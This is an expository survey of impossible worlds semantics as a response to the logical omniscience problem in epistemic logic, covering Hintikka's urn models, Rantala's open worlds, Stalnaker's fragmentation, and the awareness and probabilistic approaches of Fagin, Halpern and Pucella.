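# Impossible worlds semantics as a response to the logical omniscience problem

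## The logical omniscience problem and Hintikka's diagnosis, 1962–1975

Epistemic logic is the study of reasoning about knowledge and belief. Its standard models use possible worlds, which are complete and logically consistent ways things could be. On this account, a person knows something when it holds in every possible world she has not ruled out. The account is simple and mathematically well behaved, but it implies that someone who knows some things also knows everything that follows logically from them, along with every truth of logic. Few people accept this consequence, called logical omniscience, at face value.

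Impossible worlds semantics is a family of responses to the problem. It keeps the idea that knowing something means ruling out worlds, but adds impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be and in which some law of classical logic fails. A consequence that a person has not drawn can then be false in a world she has not ruled out. The proposal goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who had earlier given epistemic logic its possible-worlds interpretation.

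### Knowledge as truth in all accessible worlds

G.H. von Wright began the formal study of epistemic logic in 1951. Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted epistemic logic in terms of possible worlds and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, has been the field's foundational text ever since. Hintikka later called the phrase "possible worlds" "a symptom of intellectual megalomania" and preferred "scenarios". Jago (2006) points out in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that Hintikka had used "possible worlds" in the title of one of his own papers.

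Jago illustrates the idea with someone who cannot see outside and does not know whether it is raining. Some of the worlds she takes seriously are therefore rainy and others are dry. When she looks out of the window and sees rain, she drops the dry ones. It is now raining in every world that remains, and that is what her knowledge that it is raining consists in.

Formally, a model has a set W of worlds and, for each agent, a relation R between worlds. "wRv" means that v is accessible from w: nothing the agent knows at w rules v out. With "KA" for "the agent knows that A", the clause for knowledge is:

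> KA is true at w if and only if A is true at every v in W such that wRv.

Omniscience follows from the clause for K. Suppose that KA is true at w and that A entails B, so that no possible world makes A true and B false. By the clause, A is true at every world accessible from w. Since these are all possible worlds, B is true at each of them too, so KB is true at w. The same argument works with several premises. The agent also knows every logical truth, because a logical truth holds at every possible world and therefore at every accessible one.

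Logicians often impose conditions on the relation R, for instance that every world be accessible from itself, which guarantees that whatever an agent knows is true. The derivation holds with or without such conditions. It can be blocked only by rejecting the clause itself or the assumption that every accessible world obeys logic.

### The closure principles

A set is closed under a rule if it contains everything the rule yields from its members. Logical omniscience is really a bundle of closure principles about the set of things an agent knows. Jago lists seven, two of which come to the same thing on ordinary assumptions. That leaves six:

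- Entailment: if the things she knows entail B, she knows B.
- Logical truth: she knows every logical truth.
- Logical equivalence: if she knows A, and A is logically equivalent to B, she knows B.
- Known implication: if she knows A and knows that if A then B, she knows B.
- Conjunction: if she knows that A and B, she knows A and she knows B.
- Disjunction: if she knows A, she knows that A or B, for any B whatever.

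The first implies all the others and is the least believable. Fermat's Last Theorem is the usual counterexample. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is a whole number greater than 2. The theorem plausibly follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the arithmetic of whole numbers. Yet Bjerring and Tang (2023) observe in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that first-year students can believe the axioms without believing the theorem. Andrew Wiles could also do this before he proved the theorem in the 1990s.

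The standard account also implies, just as implausibly, that everyone knows all logical truths. One of Bjerring and Tang's examples, relettered, is ¬(P → Q) → ¬((¬P → ¬R) → ¬(¬P → ¬Q)). Anyone can confirm with an eight-row truth table that this is a tautology, but on the standard account everyone knew it before checking. The account also implies that everyone knows tautologies too long to read in a lifetime.

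Closure under equivalence is stronger than it looks. Any two logical truths are equivalent, so a person who knows that if it is raining then it is raining would know every logical truth. Together with the conjunction principle, it also restores closure under entailment for single premises. Whenever A entails B, A is equivalent to "A and B", so whoever knows A knows "A and B", and therefore knows B. The conjunction principle is the hardest of the six to give up, since someone who claims to know that it is sunny and windy but not to know that it is windy seems not to understand "and". Closure under equivalence is therefore the better candidate for rejection.

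Known implication is a less clear case. Almost anyone can take a single step of it, and a person who knows both premises but misses the conclusion has perhaps just failed to put them together. But the principle also applies to its own results. Bjerring and Tang credit the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo with the point that a chain of obvious entailments can add up to one that is not obvious. Under the principle, an agent who knows the axioms of a system whose only rule is modus ponens would know every theorem. The disjunction principle has a different flaw. The inference is trivial, but B can be any sentence, including one about quarks for someone who has never heard of quarks.

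### The defence of 1962

Hintikka saw the difficulty in 1962, before it had a name, and at first he kept the rules but reinterpreted them. He granted that a person can consistently say that she knows certain premises and that, for all she knows, their conclusion is false, but he called this position "indefensible". If someone showed her, by an argument she would be willing to accept, that the conclusion follows from what she says she knows, it would be irrational for her to keep saying that she does not know whether it is true. On this reading, the step from KA to KB means that she could not, under questioning, keep claiming to know A while denying that she knows B, whether or not she has already worked out B.

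Roderick Chisholm objected in 1963, to begin with, to the word. A report that somebody has missed a consequence may be perfectly true, and whatever deserves criticism is her neglect to draw it. The more damaging complaint, which Chisholm noticed first and Max Hocutt took up, is that the defence is circular. Jago reconstructs it as follows. On Hintikka's official definition, knowing the premises but not q is indefensible when there is an argument from the premises to q that the agent would accept. This fails to match his logic in both directions:

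- Nearly everyone accepts at once that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. The logic does not count this among the things everybody must know, because it is not a truth of logic.
- An intuitionist, who rejects some classical forms of proof, will not accept certain arguments that the logic treats as binding on her. Nor will anybody accept an argument whose sentences are too long to parse.

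The definition can be made to match the logic only by dropping the requirement of the agent's acceptance and asking only that a proof of q from the premises exist. The definition then fits the logic exactly but explains nothing, because it restates the rule that needed defending, namely that the agent knows q if q has a proof from what she knows. Hocutt concluded that epistemic logic, understood this way, is "merely logic applied to the propositional contents" of knowledge claims.

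The logic is still useful. Computer scientists in particular have found the idealisation harmless for some purposes, and one can read K as describing a superhuman reasoner, or the knowledge implicit in what a real agent knows. But neither reading describes what the student with the Peano axioms actually knows.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

By 1975 Hintikka's attitude had shifted. His paper *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975), which Hintikka (1989) later reprinted in a collection, begins by conceding that omniscience is "obviously mistaken" and that it seems a grave objection to the whole possible-worlds treatment. He presented the difficulty as a clash between four claims, which in Jago's rendering come to this:

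1. An agent knows that A, at a world w, if and only if A is true at every world epistemically accessible from w.
2. There are cases where an agent knows that A, where A logically implies B, and where she does not know that B.
3. The logical truths are exactly the sentences that hold at all possible worlds.
4. All epistemically possible worlds, and therefore all accessible ones, are logically possible.

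By claim 2, some agent knows that A but not that B, even though A implies B. Since she does not know that B, claim 1 implies that there is an accessible world v where B is not true. Since she knows that A, A is true at v. By claim 4, v is logically possible. Since A implies B, "if A then B" is a logical truth, so by claim 3 it is true at v. Then B is also true at v, which is a contradiction.

These claims can't all be true. Claim 1 is the analysis that Hintikka wanted to save, and claim 3 is close to a definition of logical truth. Hintikka also accepted claim 2, though it is more tempting to reject. An old argument against it holds that the conclusion of a valid argument is already contained in its premises, so deduction yields no new information and nobody can know the premises without knowing the conclusion. Jago supports Hintikka with the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose first proof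 taught the mathematicians who saw it something new. Logical results can surprise people, which would be odd if they had known them all along.

That leaves claim 4, which Hintikka thought was the obvious source of the problem and which people usually assume "tacitly, maybe even unwittingly". His positive reason for rejecting it was that people cannot follow the consequences of what they know without limit, so they may have to consider options that "only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". The accessible worlds are then those that appear possible to the agent, given how far she can follow the consequences of what she knows. For example, a number theorist in 1980 had not ruled out a solution to Fermat's equation, so her accessible worlds included an impossible one where the axioms of arithmetic held and Fermat's Last Theorem failed. Claim 1, unaltered, then correctly implies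 that she knew the axioms but did not know the theorem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) motivates impossible worlds in much the same way, arguing that we gain knowledge by ruling out would-be possibilities, which often turn out to be impossible. Philosophers have used the term "impossible world" in several senses, the narrowest being a world where some sentence and its negation both hold. The omniscience problem calls for a wider definition, on which an impossible world is one where some law of classical logic fails. Such a world need not contain a contradiction; for instance, "A or not-A" may fail there for some A.

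Rejecting claim 4 blocks the derivation of omniscience but does not settle what the new worlds are like. This matters because it may have been an open question whether Fermat's theorem was false, but no one should be unsure whether 0 is 1. Hintikka wanted worlds "so subtly inconsistent that the inconsistency could not be known" by an everyday logician. For these he turned to Veikko Rantala's models, in which the set of individuals can change as the world is inspected. Other logicians have let impossible worlds assign truth values to sentences arbitrarily.

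### Stalnaker's defence of possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker, in his book *Inquiry* (1984), took the opposite course. He kept claim 4 and explained away the apparent cases of claim 2.

He was committed to possible worlds because of his view of belief. As Bjerring and Tang summarise it, a person believes that P when she is in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if P, and because of P or something that entails P. Belief depends on the surroundings roughly as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. If A entails B, then B holds wherever A holds, so a state that depends on A in this way is also a belief that B. The theory therefore predicts that belief is closed under entailment, which leaves him to explain why people seem to fall so far short of closure.

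Stalnaker's first explanation concerns language. If a proposition is just a set of possible worlds, there is only one necessary proposition, the set of all possible worlds, and everybody knows it. But a person can fail to know that a particular string of symbols expresses that proposition, which is a contingent fact about the symbols. A student who doesn't recognize a long formula as a tautology knows the truth it expresses but doesn't know that the formula expresses it.

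This explanation is incomplete, as Stalnaker himself acknowledged, because facts about sentences have logical consequences too. Suppose a logician knows that each axiom of a system expresses a necessary truth and that the rules preserve this property. It follows that each theorem expresses a necessary truth. If her knowledge is closed under entailment, she knows this of every theorem, so the omniscience problem recurs for knowledge about sentences. Lawrence Powers, Saul Kripke and Hartry Field had all raised versions of this objection.

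So Stalnaker added a second explanation, fragmentation. A person can be in several belief states at once, each consistent and closed under entailment, and each guiding her behaviour in different circumstances. She knows whatever at least one of them contains. David Lewis, who held a similar view, gave the example of having once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) builds a decision theory on the idea. In one of its cases, two people know how to spell "dreamt", but only one of them manages to complete a six-letter crossword entry ending in MT. The other has the information but cannot access it for this task.

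Fragmentation stops an agent from combining premises that she keeps in different places. It doesn't block inferences from a single premise, since each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so only the linguistic explanation can account for her failure to draw those inferences. Bjerring and Tang grant both explanations but argue that the combination still fails. Suppose a complicated sentence C follows from a few premise sentences by simple rules, and that within one fragment the agent understands the premises, knows that they express truths, and knows the rules. If the first new sentence in the derivation failed to express a truth at some world accessible in that fragment, she would not know the rule that yields it, contrary to what was assumed. So she knows that it expresses a truth, and the same reasoning applies to each later sentence, down to C. Two premises and the rules for "not"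 and "if" are enough to give her knowledge of theorems far beyond any human's powers. Bjerring and Tang call this local omniscience.

A defender might reply that no single fragment holds the premises and the rules together. But the fragments must then be very small, which leaves ordinary competence unexplained. Nothing would ensure that a person who accepts "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" also accepts that there are many fountains in Rome. Elga and Rayo disclaim any neat match between their fragments and the parts of a realistic psychology. This helps against the objection that tiny fragments are unrealistic, but it does not explain ordinary competence. Another reply is that the agent may know a rule in general and fail to recognise an instance of it. People do this, typically when they cannot make out the form of a long formula. But this agent understands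 the sentences in front of her, and it is hard to say what else could stop her from recognising the instance. A first-year logic student with the axioms and the rule on one sheet of paper seems to have everything in view at once, yet she still does not know the theorems.

Some defenders of possible worlds have accepted part of this criticism. In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal keeps Stalnaker's view that mathematical ignorance is about what sentences express, but she criticises his appeal to fragmentation and turns to a computational model of knowledge and belief. This amounts to giving up the first of Hintikka's four claims.

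## Urn models: worlds whose stock of individuals changes, 1975

Once Hintikka gave up the assumption that every accessible world obeys logic, he needed impossible worlds that a competent reasoner could mistake for possible ones. He found them by reinterpreting the quantifiers, "every" and "some". In ordinary first-order logic, a quantifier always ranges over the same domain of individuals, but in an urn model, the individuals available to a quantifier can change as someone works through a sentence. Veikko Rantala set out the mathematics in *Urn models* (1975), and Hintikka applied it to knowledge the same year.

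### A game for "every" and "some"

Hintikka treats the evaluation of a sentence as a game between two players, whom logicians usually call Eloise and Abelard. Eloise starts as the defender of the sentence and Abelard as its attacker. They work through the sentence from the outside in, by these rules:

- At "some x is such that …", the defender draws an individual from the domain, and play continues with what the sentence says about that individual.
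- At "every x is such that …", the attacker draws the individual.
- At "A or B", the defender chooses which of the two to play. At "A and B", the attacker chooses.
- At "not-A", the players swap roles and continue with A.
- When no logical words are left, the defender wins if the remaining simple sentence is true, and the attacker wins if it is false.

A sentence is true if Eloise has a winning strategy, meaning a way to win however Abelard plays. For "everyone admires someone", Abelard draws a person, Eloise draws a second, and she wins if the first admires the second. She has a winning strategy if and only if everyone admires someone.

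The domain works like an urn of balls in probability theory. In classical logic, the players put each individual back before the next draw. They could also draw without replacement, so that "someone admires everyone" would mean that someone admires everyone else. More generally, the individuals available at each draw can depend on which ones were drawn before. *A Sequent Calculus for Urn Logic* (French 2015) discusses the sentence "In all of John's classes he fails three students". On its natural reading, the choice of a class determines which students are available next.

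### Rantala's definition

An urn model has two parts. One is an ordinary first-order model, with a domain D and a specification of which individuals each predicate holds of. The other is an urn sequence S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, where Sᵢ contains every sequence of i individuals that the players could draw in their first i draws. As French reports them, Rantala's conditions amount to this:

1. S₁ = D.
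2. A sequence (a₁, …, aᵢ) is in Sᵢ if and only if, for some individual b in D, the longer sequence (a₁, …, aᵢ, b) is in Sᵢ₊₁.

The first draw is from the full domain, and the individuals available for each later draw may depend on all the draws before it. The urn is never empty.

An urn model is invariant if every draw is from the full domain, whatever the players drew before. Formally, Sᵢ contains all sequences of i individuals from D, for every i. The model is d-invariant if this holds for the first d draws. Rantala's first condition makes every urn model at least 1-invariant. Invariant models behave exactly like classical models and are the possible worlds. The other urn models, called changing models, serve as Hintikka's impossible worlds.

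The phrase "whatever the players drew before" is essential. Jago defines invariance more weakly, requiring only that each individual be available at each draw after some history or other. This wrongly admits a kind of drawing without replacement. In an example adapted from French, the domain is {a, b}, and the players can draw either person first. After a they can draw only b, after b only a, and from the third draw on both are back in the urn. Each person is available at each draw after some history, so the model meets Jago's definition. But if a is happy and b is unhappy, the sentence "someone is such that he is unhappy and everyone is happy", or ∃x(¬Hx ∧ ∀yHy), is true in this model, although it is a contradiction in classical logic. Eloise draws b, who is unhappy, and if Abelard then attacks "everyone is happy", he can draw only a, who is happy.

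Some versions of urn semantics give a different verdict. M.J. Cresswell and P. Olin let the urn depend only on the individuals that the remaining formula mentions. "Everyone is happy" mentions no individuals, so on their version Abelard draws from the full urn and wins. French follows Rantala in letting individuals drawn earlier affect the urn even when the remaining formula does not mention them.

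### Depth as a measure of competence

The depth of a sentence is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. A simple sentence has depth 0, each quantifier adds 1 to the depth of what follows it, and negation leaves depth unchanged. "A and B" has the depth of its deeper part, since Abelard chooses one part and the players play only that part; the same goes for "A or B". A game on a sentence of depth d therefore takes at most d draws.

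A d-invariant model therefore agrees with the classical model over the same domain on every sentence of depth d or less. In each of the first d draws, the players of the two games choose from the same individuals. The final simple sentences also have the same truth values, because the two models interpret the predicates identically. Any winning strategy in one game is then a winning strategy in the other. The models can disagree only about deeper sentences, whose games may reach a draw where the urn has changed.

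Hintikka uses d to measure a reasoner's logical competence. He argues that to work out what a sentence of depth d means, a person has to consider up to d successive draws, but she has "no logically binding reason" to consider more. He wants worlds that "vary so subtly as to be indistinguishable from invariant ones" at her level of analysis. For a reasoner of competence d, these are the d-invariant worlds, and every world accessible to her is d-invariant.

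The rest of the theory stays the same. A reasoner of competence d therefore knows every logical truth of depth d or less but may not know deeper ones. Her knowledge is closed under what Jago calls d-consequence. B is a d-consequence of A if B is true in every d-invariant urn model in which A is true.

### A contradiction that comes out true

Suppose that the domain is again {a, b}. The players can draw either person first, but only a in the second and later draws. Both a and b admire a, and nobody admires b. Consider the sentence:

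> Someone is admired by no one, and everyone admires everyone.
>
> ∃x∀y¬Ryx ∧ ∀x∀yRxy, where Rxy means "x admires y"

This is a contradiction in classical logic, because if everyone admires everyone, then everyone admires the person whom no one admires. In the urn model, however, Eloise can defend it against either of Abelard's choices.

If Abelard chooses the first half, Eloise draws b. He then needs an admirer of b, but he can draw only a, and a does not admire b. If he chooses the second half, he makes both draws himself, looking for a pair where the first person does not admire the second. His first draw can be a or b, but his second has to be a, and both a and b admire a. Eloise wins either way, so the sentence is true.

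The sentence has depth 2, and the model is 1-invariant but not 2-invariant. A reasoner of competence 1 can regard this world as possible, and if it is accessible to her, she does not know that the sentence is false. The world is not accessible to a reasoner of competence 2, because she considers the second draw and would notice that b has gone. Only a law about quantifiers fails in this world. Each simple statement about who admires whom is still either true or false, and no sentence is true together with its negation.

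### Contradictions that are too easy to see

Some of these worlds are obviously impossible. The happiness model is also only 1-invariant, so a reasoner of competence 1 can take seriously a world where someone is unhappy and everyone is happy. It is hard to believe that anyone who understands the word "everyone" could do this.

Mendonça (2022), in *Game Semantics, Quantifiers and Logical Omniscience*, objects that urn models leave almost no first-order truths obvious. He proves that in unrestricted urn semantics, first-order validity amounts to little more than validity in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and" and "or". His models are less restricted than Rantala's, because he allows the first draw to come from only part of the domain. In his example, the domain is {a, b}, but the players can draw only a first and only b second. Rantala's first condition excludes that model, and requiring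 d-invariance for a higher d excludes many more. So the theorem does not refute Hintikka's proposal, though the objection is fair for reasoners of low competence.

Mendonça's remedy is based on what a competent speaker must know to understand "every". She need not have thought of every individual that "everything is F" covers, but she must know that if somebody presents her with an individual, the sentence is true only if that individual is F. Mendonça therefore requires urn models to be cumulative, meaning that every individual the players have already drawn stays available.

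This removes both contradictions above. In the happiness game, b stays in the urn, so Abelard can draw b and win. In the admiration game, for Eloise to win, the person she draws as admired by no one must not admire himself, because he stays in the urn for the second draw. But he must also admire himself, because Abelard can draw him twice when attacking "everyone admires everyone".

Other contradictions can still be true in cumulative models. Suppose that after drawing a the players can draw only a, and after drawing b only b, and that a admires himself while b does not. This model is cumulative, yet it makes true "someone admires everyone, and someone is admired by no one", because Eloise can draw a to defend the first half and b to defend the second. Most people would quickly see that the admirer of everyone has to admire the unadmired person too. An advantage of Mendonça's system is that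 a finite procedure can determine whether a sentence is true in some cumulative model, whereas no such procedure exists for classical first-order models in general. But the system still treats ordinary reasoners as ignorant of some things they know.

A reasoner of competence 2 would rule out this last contradiction. She would also know every other logical truth of depth 2, however long and complicated.

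### What depth fails to measure

Jago argues that the link between depth and competence breaks down. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem of depth n. An unrelated sentence of depth n − 1 follows from other things she knows, all of depth n or less, but she has not noticed this. If understanding the theorem takes n draws, as Hintikka suggests, her competence is at least n and all her accessible worlds are n-invariant. She then counts as knowing the unrelated sentence merely because she has proved the theorem.

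Hintikka could instead allow her some accessible worlds that are not n-invariant, so that she could fail to know the second sentence. But she has just proved a theorem of depth n, so it would be odd to put her logical competence below n. Either the theory implies that she knows something she doesn't, or d no longer reflects what she can do.

I think simple cases bear Jago out.

Fermat's Last Theorem quantifies over four numbers, so it has depth 4 in a language with symbols for addition, powers and order. The statement that any four numbers have the same sum when added in reverse order also has depth 4, but it is easy to see that it is true. Depth also depends on phrasing. "Someone is unhappy, and everyone is happy", with the quantifiers side by side, has depth 1 and is false in every urn model. A logically equivalent version with one quantifier nested inside the other has depth 2 and is true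 in some urn models.

*On Learning to Prove* (2019) describes in a footnote a related idea of Hintikka's that offers a partial reply. Any first-order sentence of depth d is equivalent to a list of alternatives called constituents, each of which describes a kind of world as fully as d nested quantifiers allow. Some constituents are trivially inconsistent, and a check of their form reveals this. Other inconsistent constituents pass the check and fail it only when they are expanded into descriptions of greater depth. Hintikka proposed that these describe the impossible worlds that look possible.

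On this account, a contradiction is harder to find the further a reasoner has to expand it, so two sentences of the same depth can differ greatly in difficulty. Under d-invariance, by contrast, a reasoner of competence d can see every contradiction of depth d. The expansion-based account is also closer to mathematical experience because, as Mendonça notes, nobody can specify in advance when the search for a contradiction will end. However, Jago's problem returns in a milder form, because a reasoner who can expand descriptions by a certain amount would still count as knowing everything that this much expansion reveals, including results she has never considered.

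### Omniscience about "not", "and" and "or"

Jago's other objection applies however one measures competence. Players draw from the urn only at quantifiers, and the rules for "not", "and" and "or" are classical, so every propositional tautology is true in every urn model, as Rantala proved in his original paper. Every agent therefore knows every propositional tautology, however long, even at competence 1. Knowledge is also closed under propositional consequence. Constituents don't help either, because a contradiction without quantifiers is equivalent to an empty list of constituents, so the reasoner can reject it at once.

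Mendonça answers this objection, which Sequoiah-Grayson has also raised, by arguing that omniscience is a problem with several parts and that there is no harm in treating the quantifiers first. He also suggests that the approach might extend to "and", since the attacker, Abelard, chooses between A and B much as he draws an individual at "every", but it is not clear how this would work. If Abelard could not choose B, then "A and B" would be true in some worlds where B is false, and an agent could know "A and B" without knowing B, which violates the most plausible of the closure principles. Mendonça leaves the extension as a conjecture. Rantala's own later models instead allow sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" to break the classical rules as well.

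## Worlds that obey no logic, or a weaker one, 1973–2011

In two papers from 1982, Rantala replaced his urn models with models whose impossible worlds need not obey any logic. Cresswell had made a more cautious proposal in 1973, in which impossible worlds obey a weaker logic. Rantala's models avoid every form of omniscience, but critics doubt that they still explain anything about knowledge. Models with a weaker logic explain more but do not eliminate omniscience entirely.

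### Rantala's models of 1982

Wansing, in *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief* (1990), defines a Rantala model by four components:

- a set W of possible worlds, with at least one member;
- a set W* of impossible worlds;
- an accessibility relation R, which can link worlds of either kind;
- a valuation V, which makes each sentence either true or not true at each world.

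At possible worlds, V follows the usual rules. "Not-A" is true if and only if A is not true, and "A and B" is true if and only if both parts are. Hintikka's clause for KA is unchanged, though some of the accessible worlds may now be impossible. At impossible worlds, V assigns a value to each sentence separately, however complex, so "p and q" can be true where p is not. The philosopher Graham Priest later called such worlds open worlds. A sentence is valid if it is true at every possible world of every model.

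A model with two worlds is enough to violate the disjunction principle, which says that whoever knows A also knows "A or B". Let w be a possible world where p is true, and let u be an open world where p is the only true sentence. Both are accessible from w. Since p is true at both, the agent knows p at w. "p or q" is true at w, where the usual rules apply, but not at u, so she does not know "p or q" at w.

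The other closure principles fail in the same way, because one can always add an accessible open world where the premises are true and the conclusion is not. One such world makes "A and B" true but not A, another makes A and "if A then B" true but not B, and a third makes no logical truth true. The only inference that always preserves knowledge is the inference from A to A.

Validity depends only on possible worlds, where the connectives behave classically outside the scope of K. Wansing notes that the resulting logic is exactly classical propositional logic. It therefore has no valid principles specific to knowledge. "She knows that p or she does not know that p", for instance, is valid only because it has the form "A or not-A".

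Wansing regards this as an advantage. First-order logic has no specific principles for a predicate like "is red", so if we want some, we add them as a theory. He proposes to treat "knows" the same way, starting with no principles and adding those that suit the agent. The modeller adds them by restricting the valuation. If B must be true at every open world where A and "if A then B" are true, knowledge is closed under known implication. If, in addition, every sentence true at all the possible worlds in the model must be true at accessible open worlds, the result is the standard logic, including omniscience. The modeller can also apply a restriction only to some sentences, such as short ones.

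### Is an open world just a list?

Jago argues that open worlds add nothing to a bare list of the sentences that the agent knows. His argument runs as follows:

1. Take the sentences that are true at every world accessible from w. By the clause for K, these are the sentences that the agent knows at w.
2. Any set of sentences whatever is the set of truths at some open world. So there is an open world u that makes true exactly the sentences she knows.
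3. Make u the only world accessible from w. The agent still knows exactly what she knew before.
4. Now discard u and keep the list of its truths. KA is true at w if and only if A is on the list.

By the third step, knowledge can no longer be pictured as ruling out worlds, because only one world is accessible and there is nothing to rule out. The fourth step removes the worlds too, leaving a list. Logicians had proposed such lists before, and defenders of worlds had objected that a list merely represents what an agent knows and gives no insight into knowledge. If Jago is right, defenders of worlds cannot make this objection and also use open worlds.

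One reply is that conditions on the accessibility relation are useful because they can, for instance, guarantee that whatever an agent knows is true. But a list can guarantee this too if we allow only truths on it. Other conditions make agents know that they know whatever they know, or know that they don't know whatever they don't know. A list can also have these properties, and Jago points out that a person too limited to draw every consequence of her knowledge is probably too limited for perfect introspection anyway.

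His better reply is that worlds also represent what is possible for all the agent knows, namely whatever is true at some accessible world. Suppose one agent has two accessible open worlds, the first with only p and q true and the second with only p and not-q true. Another agent has a single accessible open world where only p is true. Both agents know p and nothing else. But q is possible in this sense only for the first agent, and a list of known sentences doesn't record this difference. One could record it with a separate list for each option the agent considers, but those lists would themselves be open worlds.

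This reply saves open worlds only if the model correctly identifies the agent's live possibilities, and Rantala's definition does not help with that. Under his definition, a world where only "p and not-p" is true can be accessible to anybody, although, as Jago says, even an agent with very few cognitive resources can see that this is impossible. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, likewise grants that worlds where "anything goes" easily model agents who cannot make the most elementary deductions, but finds it much harder to model agents with some competence.

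### Awareness, algorithms and lists

In the 1980s, AI researchers developed several rival logics of belief, most of which rejected impossible worlds. Joseph Halpern, a leading figure in this work, complained in a survey that nobody had motivated impossible worlds very well. He and Ronald Fagin proposed instead that an agent explicitly believes A when A is true at every accessible world, all of which are possible, and A belongs to a set of sentences she is aware of. She can then fail to believe a consequence of her beliefs because she is not aware of it.

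Wansing shows that every model of this kind has an equivalent Rantala model. For each possible world w, he adds one open world, accessible from w, that makes true exactly the sentences in the agent's awareness set at w. A sentence is then true at every accessible world if and only if it meets both of Fagin and Halpern's conditions. He gives similar constructions for four other logics. In one of them, also by Fagin and Halpern, an agent is a "society of minds" and believes whatever at least one of these minds believes, much as in the theory of fragmentation.

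The result shows that impossible worlds are at least as general as their rivals, but Jago's criticism applies to some of the constructions. For the society of minds, Wansing adds an open world and stipulates that the sentences true there are the ones the agent believes. This gives the agent the same beliefs as the original model but doesn't explain why she has them. The construction for awareness is more informative because it divides the agent's limits into what her evidence leaves open and what she fails to consider.

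Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare impossible worlds with three alternatives: a list of known sentences, awareness, and "algorithmic knowledge", on which an agent knows A if her algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about A. For any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model where the agent knows exactly those sentences. In the list model, the list contains only those sentences. In the algorithmic model, the algorithm answers "Yes" only to them. In the impossible worlds model, the only accessible world is an open world where exactly those sentences are true. In the awareness model, the agent is aware of exactly those sentences and no world is accessible, so every sentence is trivially true at all accessible worlds and awareness alone determines what she knows.

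So the equivalence depends on allowing awareness models with no accessible worlds. If at least one world must be accessible, an agent in an awareness model can only believe sentences that are true together at some possible world, so she can't believe both p and not-p. In an impossible-worlds model she can, provided that all her accessible worlds are impossible.

If we also require the impossible-worlds model to have an accessible possible world, an agent cannot believe both p and not-p in either model, but a small difference remains. In an impossible-worlds model, an agent who knows that she knows A must know A. In an awareness model she need not, because A can be in her awareness set at every accessible world but not at the actual one. When the actual world is itself accessible, the two approaches validate the same principles.

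### What probability changes

The gap is much wider once the agent has degrees of belief. Halpern and Pucella give each accessible world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and define the probability of a sentence as the total weight of the worlds where it is true. There must now be at least one accessible world, because otherwise the weights could not add up to 1.

In an awareness model, all these worlds are possible, so the ordinary laws of probability hold. Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability, every tautology has probability 1, and the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. The awareness set limits what the agent knows but has no role in the definition of probability, so she is still omniscient in her degrees of belief.

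With impossible worlds these laws fail. Suppose that a possible world has weight 2/3 and an open world has weight 1/3, and that some long tautology is true at the first but not at the second. The tautology then has probability 2/3, although "p or not-p" can have probability 1 in the same model. The probabilities of A and not-A can add up to more than 1 if an open world with positive weight makes both true, and to less than 1 if it makes neither true. The probability of a single sentence need only lie between 0 and 1.

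This is an advantage if the probabilities describe the agent's own confidence. A person who has not checked a tautology may reasonably be uncertain of it, and an awareness model cannot represent that. If the probabilities describe objective chances, equivalent sentences should have the same probability, as they do in the awareness model.

Halpern and Pucella also argue that approaches with the same expressive power can describe an agent's ignorance differently. Their example is Alice, who does not know whether a large number n is prime. If n is prime, an awareness model can give her one accessible world, where n is prime, and leave "n is prime" out of her awareness set. This captures her failure to work out the answer, but not that she considers both answers possible. An impossible-worlds model gives her two accessible worlds, one where n is prime and one where it is composite. An algorithmic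 model would have to specify a primality test, and Alice may have none in mind.

Philosophers have argued at length about the metaphysical status of impossible worlds, and Stalnaker's *Impossibilities* (1996) is part of that debate. But Halpern and Pucella observe that few people have asked how to construct these worlds for a given case. They suggest starting from the agent's own incomplete description of her situation. If Alice cares about k numbers, her description allows each to be prime or composite, which gives 2ᵏ worlds, all but one of them impossible. A simple test removes the worlds that are clearly impossible. It might establish that 3 is prime, but not whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. As Alice computes more, the test becomes more powerful and she rules out more worlds.

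This makes Hintikka's picture of knowledge useful again, since what Alice knows now depends on which worlds she has excluded. But her worlds are impossible only in their arithmetic. "Not", "and" and "or" behave classically at all 2ᵏ worlds, so she still knows every propositional consequence of what she knows.

### Worlds with a weaker logic

Cresswell used impossible worlds to distinguish logically equivalent propositions, such as the proposition that every transitive, irreflexive relation is asymmetric and the proposition that a = a. The first can fail at an impossible world where the second holds. In 1973 Cresswell divided worlds into classical and nonclassical ones. At a nonclassical world, "not" might behave as intuitionists think it does, so that "not-not-A" does not guarantee A.

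Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, used worlds with a weaker logic to describe what an AI system's knowledge base contains. He found the usual possible-worlds models unsuitable for this. His worlds, which he called situations, can make a simple sentence true, false, both or neither. Truth and falsity therefore need separate clauses:

| Sentence | True at a world if and only if | False at a world if and only if |
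| --- | --- | --- |
| p | the valuation makes p true there | the valuation makes p false there |
| not-A | A is false there | A is true there |
| A and B | A and B are both true there | A or B (or both) is false there |
| A or B | A or B (or both) is true there | A and B are both false there |

At a possible world, each simple sentence is either true or false but not both, so the clauses give the same results as the ordinary truth tables. An agent explicitly believes A if A is true at every accessible situation. She implicitly believes A if A is true at every possible world that agrees with some accessible situation on everything the situation settles. Her implicit beliefs are therefore those she would hold, given her explicit beliefs, if she were logically omniscient.

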